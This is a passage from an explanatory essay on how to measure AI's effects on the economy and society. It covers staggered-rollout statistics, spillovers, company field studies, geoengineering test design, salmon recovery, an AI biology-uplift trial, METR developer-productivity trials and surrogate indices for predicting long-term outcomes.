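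Borusyak and colleagues correct the estimate in three steps. They fit the region and period effects using only observations from before adoption, use those effects to predict each treated region's outcome without the treatment, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. In the example, the observations from before adoption are region A in year 1 and region B in years 1 and 2. The predicted outcome for region A in year 2 is 103, and subtracting this from the actual 107 gives the correct effect of 4. The method gives no estimate for year 3, because both regions have adopted the treatment by then.

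This correction can change real results substantially. In 2008 the US government sent tax rebates to households in different weeks, in an order set by the last digits of their Social Security numbers. Common estimates were that households spent 50–90% of such a rebate within three months. Borusyak and colleagues put it at 25–37%. Households did most of their extra spending soon after the rebate arrived, and the older method gave those first weeks too much weight. The older method may therefore overstate effects that fade and understate effects that grow. The benefits of AI will probably grow as models improve and organisations learn to use them, so conventional estimates of those benefits could well be too low.

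### What happens when the last region adopts

Even a correct method stops working when no controls are left. If ten regions adopt AI in turn, one each year from 2028 to 2037, then in 2036 researchers can still compare the first region, which has had AI for eight years, with the one region that hasn't adopted it. In 2037 that last region adopts AI too, and the comparison is no longer possible. Borusyak and colleagues prove in general that if every region eventually adopts, researchers can estimate effects only over periods shorter than the gap between the first adoption and the last. Estimating effects over longer periods requires further assumptions about the effects themselves.

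The evidence gets thinner well before that. In this example, researchers can estimate the effect in the year of adoption from nine regions, but the effect eight years later from only one. Success can also end the experiment early. If early results are so good that the government lets every remaining region adopt in 2030, researchers will never get a sound estimate of any effect that takes two years or more to appear. Those could include most of the effects on children's education, job skills and trust in institutions.

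Statistical software may still print a number for the long-run effect. One common model assumes that the effect depends only on how long a region has had AI. In the two-region example, it estimates an effect of 14 in region A's second year with AI, which happens to be correct because AI added 4 in the first year in both regions. If region B had started with a better AI model and gained 9 instead of 4, the same calculation would give 9 for region A's second year, although the true figure would still be 14.

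A region that never adopts AI would solve part of this problem, but it would have to stay that way for decades. A single region is also an unreliable control, because a factory closure or flood there would look like an effect of AI in the other regions.

### When one region's gain is another's loss

So far, each region's decision has affected only that region. In the next example, adopting AI raises a region's income by 10, partly by helping its firms win customers from other regions. This competition costs each region 8 once all have adopted, and proportionally less while only some have.

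| Share of regions with AI | Change in regions with AI | Change in waiting regions | Difference between them | Average change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +6 | −4 | 10 | +1 |
| 90% | +2.8 | −7.2 | 10 | +1.8 |
| 100% | +2 | No regions waiting | Nothing to compare | +2 |

At every stage of the rollout, researchers comparing the regions will find an effect of +10. When the rollout is over, the world is better off by only 2, because each region loses 8 to competition. If each region lost 12 instead, researchers would still find +10, but the world would end up worse off by 2. Each region would still have good reason to adopt, since adopting always leaves it 10 better off than waiting.

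The model cannot detect the loss because it falls on every region equally. If s_t is the share of regions that have adopted by period t, the outcome is

Y_it = α_i + (β_t − 8s_t) + 10D_it + ε_it

The loss, 8s_t, is the same for all regions in each period, so it becomes part of the period effect, along with recessions and everything else the regions share. Researchers could try to recover it by checking whether the period effect falls as adoption spreads, but that is an interrupted time series for the whole world, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other events in the same years.

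Macroeconomists call this the *missing intercept* problem. On a graph of regional outcomes against exposure to some change, comparing regions gives the slope of the line but not the intercept, which includes the effect common to all regions. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American regions that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. They concluded that this competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period they studied. They got this national figure by scaling up a difference between regions, which works only if the effect common to all regions is small.

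Researchers can sometimes estimate the intercept from other evidence. In *The Missing Intercept*, Wolf (2023) studies the 2008 rebates, for which comparing households shows how much each one spent, but not how that spending affected prices, wages and jobs for everyone. He shows that under certain conditions an extra dollar of household spending has the same wider effects as an extra dollar of government spending, which economists have studied for decades. Their estimates suggest that a temporary increase in government spending with similar timing and financing to the rebates raises total output by about the amount spent. On this evidence the missing intercept was close to zero, so the rebates changed total consumption by about the sum of their direct effects on households. When Wolf relaxes his conditions, the method usually overstates the total effect, so he treats the result as an upper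 limit.

His method needs past changes that spread through the economy in the same way as the new one. Government spending has increased many times, but a large amount of skilled mental work has never before suddenly become cheap everywhere. For some occupations, past waves of immigration or offshoring might serve as rough substitutes, though neither involved workers that a company could copy thousands of times in a day.

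### Studies that measured spillovers by design

If spillovers stay within a town or county, researchers can measure them by treating different shares of people in different places. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, did this for a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly set the share of eligible people the programme would reach in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly selected those people within each market.

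The markets at 0% were the important addition, because job seekers there did not have to compete with anyone from the programme. In a made-up example, 40% of job seekers find a stable job when their market has no programme. In markets where half of them get help, 44% of those with help find one, but only 37% of those without it do. An ordinary trial within these markets would show a gain of 7 percentage points. Compared with markets that have no programme, job seekers with help gain 4 points and those without it lose 3, so the overall share in stable jobs rises by only half a point.

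The real results followed a similar pattern. After eight months, people in the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those outside it, but the advantage did not last. Crépon and colleagues concluded that this gain came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce or where most of the competition was between educated workers. The programme seemed to have very little net benefit. A government that had seen only the ordinary trial might have expanded the programme.

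Spillovers can also be good. In a 2022 study, the economists Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel, Paul Niehaus and Michael Walker examined one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages in rural Kenya. In some groups of villages, two-thirds of the villages received payments, and in others one-third did. The money was worth more than 15% of the local economy. Recipients spent more, and because they bought from local businesses, neighbours who had received nothing spent more too. Prices hardly rose. The researchers estimated that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours would have understated the benefit of the payments.

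AI could have both kinds of spillover. An AI system that helps applicants write better letters may only move them ahead of other applicants, as the French programme partly did. One that makes a town's clinics cheaper may leave residents with more to spend in local shops. The same design could separate the two as long as most of the effects stay local.

### Staggered rollouts inside companies

The best-known AI study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, who gained access at different times to an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents with access resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. When the assistant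 was down, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it.

This is good evidence about the productivity of individual agents, but it doesn't show what happens to their jobs. If the number of customer problems stays the same, a 15% rise in problems solved per hour means the company needs 13% fewer hours of work. If support becomes cheap enough for the company to offer more of it, hours could stay the same or rise. Other companies' customers and wages also matter, and comparing agents within one company doesn't measure them.

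In *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues study a Chinese medical-device company where the timing of a change varied by accident. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant, but few tried it. The company then told everyone to send at least 200 queries a month or risk a fine. The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose from 15% to 46% within a month. But 31% of the queries under this rule were repeats or unrelated to work, and 12% of active users' monthly totals were exactly 200.

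In July headquarters halved the target, but announced this in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the new target as binding straight away, others waited for confirmation, and 15 were still enforcing the old one in December. Gong and colleagues compared the branches month by month and found that the lower target cut queries by 29 per employee per month, or 30% of the average. About 90% of the lost queries were repeats or off-topic. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff.

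Only one of the company's two changes therefore had controls. Every branch introduced the target of 200 in the same month, so Gong and colleagues only describe what followed. For the later reduction, they could use branches still waiting for it as controls, and they checked their results with a method that avoids forbidden comparisons.

They also looked for spillovers. If staff in waiting branches had heard about the lower target and relaxed early, their query totals would have moved away from 200. Many stayed close to it. This is reassuring about the number of queries, but less so about sales. If the extra 7% came from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival, the rival lost those sales. The sales data also come from only eight branches. The branches' earlier characteristics did not predict when they switched, but choosing the order by lottery would have given better evidence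 that the early branches were not simply better managed.

### Launch dates and laws across countries

AI products and laws often reach different places at different times for commercial or political reasons, but these differences in timing may not amount to a staggered rollout of AI itself.

In May 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries and territories, but people in the European Union had to wait until July, after Ireland's data regulator had raised questions about privacy. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world over those two months would show at most the effect of having a second chatbot, because Europeans already had ChatGPT.

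As with synthetic control, a comparison with places that already use some AI usually understates its effect, but researchers can sometimes correct for this. If 70% of office workers use AI in one country and 40% do in another, and the difference in use makes output 3% higher in the first, dividing 3% by the 30-percentage-point gap gives an effect of 10% for universal use. This assumes that the effect is proportional to use and doesn't spill over the border. Rates of use are also hard to measure, because many people hide their use from employers and others get around restrictions.

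Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 was useful to researchers because it was sudden. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used it to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and traffic data showed that more people were using tools to get around internet restrictions. Their later analysis covered more than 36,000 users and measured quality as well as quantity. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better work for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

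These results are hard to combine into a general conclusion about whether ChatGPT helps programmers. Both analyses mainly measure how people coped with losing a tool they had just started using, so they provide little evidence about a country where people had never had it or had depended on it for ten years.

American states provide more units to compare, and their laws differ. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from using AI to provide therapy, shortly after Nevada had passed a similar law. Researchers could compare the number of people seeing human therapists in these states with the number elsewhere, before and after the bans. This would be a reasonable test of the law but a poor test of AI therapy, because anyone in Illinois can still describe their depression to a general-purpose chatbot. State politicians also tend to act after a local scandal or when public opinion has already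 shifted, so states that pass such laws early might have followed different trends even without them.

A law can affect people outside its jurisdiction by changing the products they use. If a developer changes its model worldwide to satisfy a European rule, users in Texas get the change too, so comparing Europe with Texas as the control will make the rule look ineffective even if it worked in both places.

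China is even less useful as a control group without AI. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but Chinese companies offer their own chatbots and publish models that companies elsewhere adapt. Comparing China with the United States could teach us something about different ways of regulating AI, but they also differ in income, politics and industry, and two countries are a small sample. Differences in launch dates and laws are more informative about quick, local outcomes, such as how many people use a product or how many complaints they make, than about slow or worldwide ones.

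### A rollout that would settle more

Governments can't control when most people get access to a chatbot, but they can choose when to fund AI themselves. For instance, a government could offer small firms free AI software and training as an experiment across 200 local labour markets. One lottery would spread the markets' starting dates over eight years. A second would decide what share of firms in each market got the offer, from none to all, and a third would decide which firms. Some markets would have no offer until the end.

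| Comparison | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Firms with and without the offer in the same market | The advantage over local competitors |
| Firms without the offer in markets where most have it, and firms in markets where none do | The local spillover |
| Whole markets with many offers and whole markets with none | The net local effect |
| Markets that started in different years, after the same length of time | Whether the effect depends on the date or on the version of the model |

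The government would have to fix the timetable in advance and keep to it even after good early results, unless waiting was clearly harming people. It should give each market only a few months' notice, so that firms have little time to react before the offer arrives. Researchers would also need to record how much AI every firm used, since many firms without the offer would buy their own. If nearly all of them did, the experiment would measure the effect of the subsidy but show hardly anything about the effect of AI.

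Two hundred markets would provide fewer than 200 independent results if most firms used the same model. Comparing markets would also fail to detect spillovers beyond the local market. For instance, the period effect would absorb a nationwide fall in the price of accounting.

Researchers could look for these wider spillovers by repeating the analysis with larger and larger units. If AI appeared to raise profits by 10% when they compared firms, 6% when they compared towns and 3% when they compared provinces, much of the firms' gain would probably be taken from nearby competitors, and the effect for the whole country might be smaller still. If the estimates stayed near 10% at every level, competition within the country would be a less likely explanation for the gain. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from countries to the whole world, because they would have no other world to compare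 it with.

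## Whether small and early trials predict the full change

Extrapolating from a trial in a few countries to the whole world means predicting the effects of a large change from those of a small one. The trial is usually also short and uses an older AI model, while the full change would be lasting and involve future AI. Any of these differences can make the prediction wrong, even if the trial had excellent controls.

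Climate scientists have studied the effects of a trial's size and length in unusual detail, because some of them want to know whether anyone could test a way of cooling the Earth before deploying it.

### Why a small test might show nothing

*Stratospheric geoengineering* would cool the Earth by adding sulphur to the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 2010 three atmospheric scientists and a philosopher argued that nobody could test the method without fully deploying it.

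A small test of cooling the Earth with sulphur may not predict the effect of a lasting programme, partly because the droplets would grow differently. In a test, an aircraft could release sulphur into clean air, and scientists could watch droplets form over the next few minutes or hours. But a lasting programme would have to keep adding sulphur to air that already contained droplets, and theory suggests that those droplets would then grow larger. Larger droplets cool the Earth less effectively, so the programme would need more sulphur than the test suggested. Scientists can't recreate these conditions in one patch of sky, because the cloud would spread.

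Their second reason was that the weather would hide the effect of a small test. The half-degree of cooling after the Pinatubo eruption came from about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Kasatochi, a volcano in Alaska, released 1.5 million tonnes in 2008, and Sarychev released about 2 million tonnes in 2009. Scientists could not distinguish any effect of either eruption on the climate from ordinary variation.

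Model simulations suggested that counteracting global warming for a few decades would take about 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, equivalent to one Pinatubo eruption every four years, and that this amount would reduce summer rain in Africa and Asia. That could threaten the food and water of more than 2 billion people. A test large enough to have measurable effects might therefore cause the harm it was supposed to check for. Stopping it suddenly would also be dangerous, because temperatures in the models then rose much faster than they would have without geoengineering.

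### What a ten-year test could establish

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* that scientists could still learn something useful from a smaller test. They used a climate model to simulate repeated changes in sunlight, with cycles of 2 to 64 years. A real test could switch the cooling on and off every few years, like the reversal designs described earlier, so that scientists could distinguish its effect from gradual global warming.

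They give a formula for the precision of such a test:

error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

The error is the standard error as a fraction of the response. The test reduces absorbed sunlight by u watts per square metre for N years, and s is the size of the response to one watt of cooling relative to the natural variation that hides it. In the model, s is 0.83 for global temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall over India.

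| Test | Error in the global temperature response | Error in the Indian rainfall response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 watts for 10 years | 95% | 293% |
| 1 watt for 10 years | 38% | 117% |
| 1 watt for 20 years | 27% | 83% |
| 0.5 watts for 80 years | 27% | 83% |
| 1 watt for 50 years | 17% | 52% |

A test half the size must run four times as long to reach the same precision, so running at half a watt for 80 years gives no more precision than running at one watt for 20.

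The smallest test in the table is about a tenth the size of the warming influence from doubling carbon dioxide, which is 3.7 watts per square metre. Its error is almost as large as the response, but MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that it could still rule out an extreme result. After ten years, scientists could be 90% confident that the true temperature response to 3.7 watts was no more than 1.5°C above their estimate. This would be useful because the worst cases matter so much in climate decisions.

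The calculation depends on scaling up from short cycles to lasting change. In the model, the temperature response over several decades is about 3.5 times as large as in a four-year cycle, because the oceans take a long time to cool. Rainfall over India reacts much faster, partly because it depends on the contrast between land and sea temperatures. When sunlight varied over two years, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global temperature change as it did under lasting change. A short test could therefore make geoengineering look much worse for the monsoon than it would be.

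Short tests can also miss harm. Slow effects, such as changes in ocean circulation, would not show up within ten years. Local effects would be hard to identify too. Even with a one-watt test, scientists would need more than 50 years in most places to detect a local temperature change with 95% confidence. A farmer whose crops failed in the third year could not find out whether the test caused the failure.

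The reply shows that the original claim was too strong about global temperature. It doesn't answer the objection about droplets, because the model only reduced sunlight and included no sulphur. Both groups of researchers expect local effects to be hard to detect. A bigger or longer test reduces the noise, but a test has to be longer to reveal slow effects and bigger to show how droplets grow in a thick cloud.

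### Salmon that spread only when there are many of them

Some effects appear only when a trial is large enough. When Walters and his colleague Ray Hilborn recommended less fishing on the Fraser River so that sockeye salmon could recover, Canadian government biologists proposed a cheaper pilot that would change the number of spawning fish at only one or a few sites and disrupt commercial fishing much less.

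Walters and Hilborn rejected the pilot because it could not test an important part of their hypothesis, which was that salmon might return to the many spawning sites they had disappeared from only if numbers rose substantially across the whole river. A pilot at one site could have given accurate results for that site but greatly underestimated the benefits of reducing fishing everywhere.

Walters based this concern on the river's pink salmon. Early in the twentieth century, a landslide blocked their way upstream and almost eliminated them from the upper basin. In the early 1950s, people saw a few thousand spawning in one upriver tributary. By the late 1980s, several million were returning to the upper tributaries. Anyone studying the fish for two or three years in the 1950s would probably have thought the new arrivals unimportant.

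Tests on bottled lake water misled scientists about algae for a similar reason, and AI tests can have the same fault. A tester could have run one of the agents from the Hugging Face incident by itself thousands of times without seeing agents cooperate.

### A biology trial that took eight months to report

AI models improve so quickly that a result can be out of date by the time people read it, a difficulty the salmon biologists didn't have.

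Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to work through a series of tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

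The trial gives only weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

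Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. To see how much AI may have changed in that time, it helps to look at *time horizons*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. If it doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

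2^(m/d)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 4 in eight months and 16 in sixteen. On that trend, the models available when the paper appeared could handle tasks four times as long as the models available when the trial began could. The treatment also changed during the trial, when participants got access to GPT-5 on the 28th day.

A fourfold increase in time horizons doesn't mean that AI helps beginners four times as much. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, while many of the participants' difficulties were practical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The biology result may therefore have become outdated more slowly than the formula suggests. Or it may have become outdated faster, because models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised models make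 far fewer such errors. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced AI.

A larger trial would have given a more precise answer about the models of mid-2025, but not a more current one. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but newer AI models keep replacing old ones, so researchers have to show why a result about an old model should apply to a new one.

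### When people refuse to work without AI

Updating a trial for newer models is hard because people may no longer want to be in the comparison group.

In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 software developers working on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, they randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they put the saving at 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

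METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and this time their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the range was from 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they chose. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

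Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 8 hours on each of three tasks and nothing on the other seven, so it saves 24% of the total time. If the developer submits the seven tasks but only one of the three that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of 8 hours out of 80, or 10% rather than 24%.

Other problems made the comparison less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken.

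METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than its estimates show. The direction of the bias supports this, but METR also relies on what developers say in interviews and surveys. In the first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. This unreliability is a serious weakness because surveys are the easiest evidence to collect when a trial becomes impractical.

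METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. The staggered rollouts inside companies largely avoided this problem because employees did not choose when they got access.

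Setting the tasks would also have a drawback, because people find new uses for a tool as it improves. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-week trial of a coding agent that covers mainly routine debugging. After the trial, users start asking the agent to migrate code. Researchers can adjust the weights if debugging falls from 80% of the work in the trial to 40% later, but no adjustment will show how well the agent migrates code if nobody used it for that during the trial.

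### Predicting long-term effects from early ones

Many of the most important effects of AI, such as those on careers or public trust, will take years to appear. Researchers can try to predict them from *surrogates*, which are early measurements related to the later outcome. Doctors, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, describe how to do this with several surrogates. Researchers use older data to work out how these early measurements predict the later outcome. They then predict the outcome for each person in the new trial, and compare the predictions for those who received the treatment with those for people who didn't. Each person's prediction is called the *surrogate index*.

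Suppose a trial of an AI tutor raises pupils' maths scores by 5 points and their reading scores by 3. In older data, each extra maths point went with $100 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each reading point with $150 more. The predicted effect on earnings is

(100 × 5) + (150 × 3) = $950 a year

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where the long-term result was already known. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect in the first year and a half was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have greatly overstated the long-term result. The surrogate index, using the same early data and records from three other places in California, predicted a nine-year average of 6.1 points.

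This is an impressive result, but researchers who didn't already know the answer could not have been sure that six quarters of data were enough. With one quarter the index predicted just 1.1 points, and with four it predicted 4.7. Athey and colleagues therefore want a library showing which surrogates have worked for which kinds of programme.

Bernard and colleagues checked the method against nine trials in poorer countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. On average it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the researchers had not measured every early change that mattered. The bias seemed smaller for simpler programmes.

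The largest technology companies run tens of thousands of experiments a year, so they have extensive experience with early results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from companies and universities, most of whom thought that a change that helps at first rarely turns out to be harmful later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

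Early results do not always predict later ones. When Facebook turned off some of its rules against low-quality content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts also said that early results are less reliable for new products and radical changes. Long tests are not typical either, since companies usually end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large. The record that reassures the experts comes mostly from modest changes to existing products, so it is poor evidence about a transformation of the whole economy.

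### When the old relationship no longer holds

The surrogate index depends on two assumptions besides a fair comparison in the trial. The first, *surrogacy*, is that the early measurements capture everything through which the treatment affects the later outcome. If an AI tutor improves test scores but makes pupils give up more easily on difficult problems, and nobody measures their persistence, the prediction will be too high. The second, *comparability*, is that the early measurements predict the later outcome in the trial as they did in the older data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both assumptions require a stable relationship between early and late outcomes. The relationship has to be the same with and without the treatment for surrogacy, and in past and present experiments for comparability.

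The AI transition threatens comparability most directly. Suppose that by the time the pupils are 30, AI does most of the work that once required good maths and reading. An extra maths point may then be worth $20 a year instead of $100, and a reading point $50 instead of $150. The tutor would still have raised maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, but the effect on earnings would be only $250 a year.

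Athey and colleagues prove that if comparability fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out an effect of any size. Researchers can say more if they assume a limit on how far the relationship could have changed. In the tutor example, if the value of each point could have moved by up to $50 in either direction, the prediction could be wrong by up to 8 × $50, or $400, and the true effect would be between $550 and $1,350. If the value could have moved by more than about $119, researchers could not tell whether the tutor raised or lowered earnings.

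Companies can also make a surrogate less reliable by targeting it. One expert whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted gave the example of a company that finds that people who return after seven days are likely to stay for months. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people return in the first week, but they may be no more likely to stay.

Evidence from completed experiments usually gives better predictions than ordinary records. But to calculate the index's weights from experiments alone, researchers need at least as many long-run experiments as the index has early measurements. Sigerson and colleagues add that the experiments should be of the same kind, because a rule based on one kind of change can be very misleading for another. A government that wanted to predict the result of the whole AI transition from five early measurements would need at least five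 completed transitions of a similar kind. The only candidates are the transitions to agriculture and industry, and neither was run as an experiment.

### Evidence that early results transfer

Researchers could find out how quickly results go out of date by repeating a trial with each new generation of AI. A repeat of the biology trial could have three groups: one with only the internet, one with the models from the original trial, and one with current models. The group with the old models would show whether a different result came from better AI or from other changes, such as more skilful participants. For this, developers would have to keep the old models available.

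When people refuse to work without AI, researchers could also give the comparison group an older model, since many of them might accept last year's tools. Researchers could then add up the yearly gains to estimate the total effect of AI, but the uncertainty would grow with each year. If the yearly comparisons are independent and each has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the four-year total has a standard error of 10 points. The total would also mean little if people were using AI for completely different tasks by then.

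To test whether small trials predict large ones, researchers could enlarge a trial in stages and publish a prediction before each stage. Suppose that when 5% of a town's firms use AI agents, local wages fall by 0.5%. If the effect is proportional, wages should fall by 2.5% when 25% of firms use them. A fall of 6% would show that the effect grows faster than adoption, as the number of salmon did once they began to spread. The first stage has to be large enough for its effect to be distinguished from ordinary variation, which the effect of the Kasatochi eruption could not be.

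The most useful check on a surrogate is whether its old relationship with the later outcome still holds among people who have recently reached that outcome. A statistics office could compare the link between exam scores and first-year earnings for pupils who left school in 2021, 2023 and 2025. If an extra maths point went with $100 more in first-year earnings for the 2021 group, $90 for the 2023 group and $60 for the 2025 group, nobody should use the 2021 figure to predict how a new tutor would affect earnings. If the figure stayed near $100 while AI spread rapidly through the jobs those pupils entered, researchers would have some reason to keep using it.

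Researchers could also publish an expiry condition with every result. Hong and colleagues, for instance, could have said that their finding would need rechecking once a model made half as many errors in choosing DNA sequences. Governments would then know when to order a new trial, instead of relying on an old one until someone happens to repeat it.

All of these checks work best when change is gradual. The salmon pilot would have kept giving consistent results at one site until there were enough fish to spread to the other sites. Similarly, every check could succeed until AI reached the decisive point.
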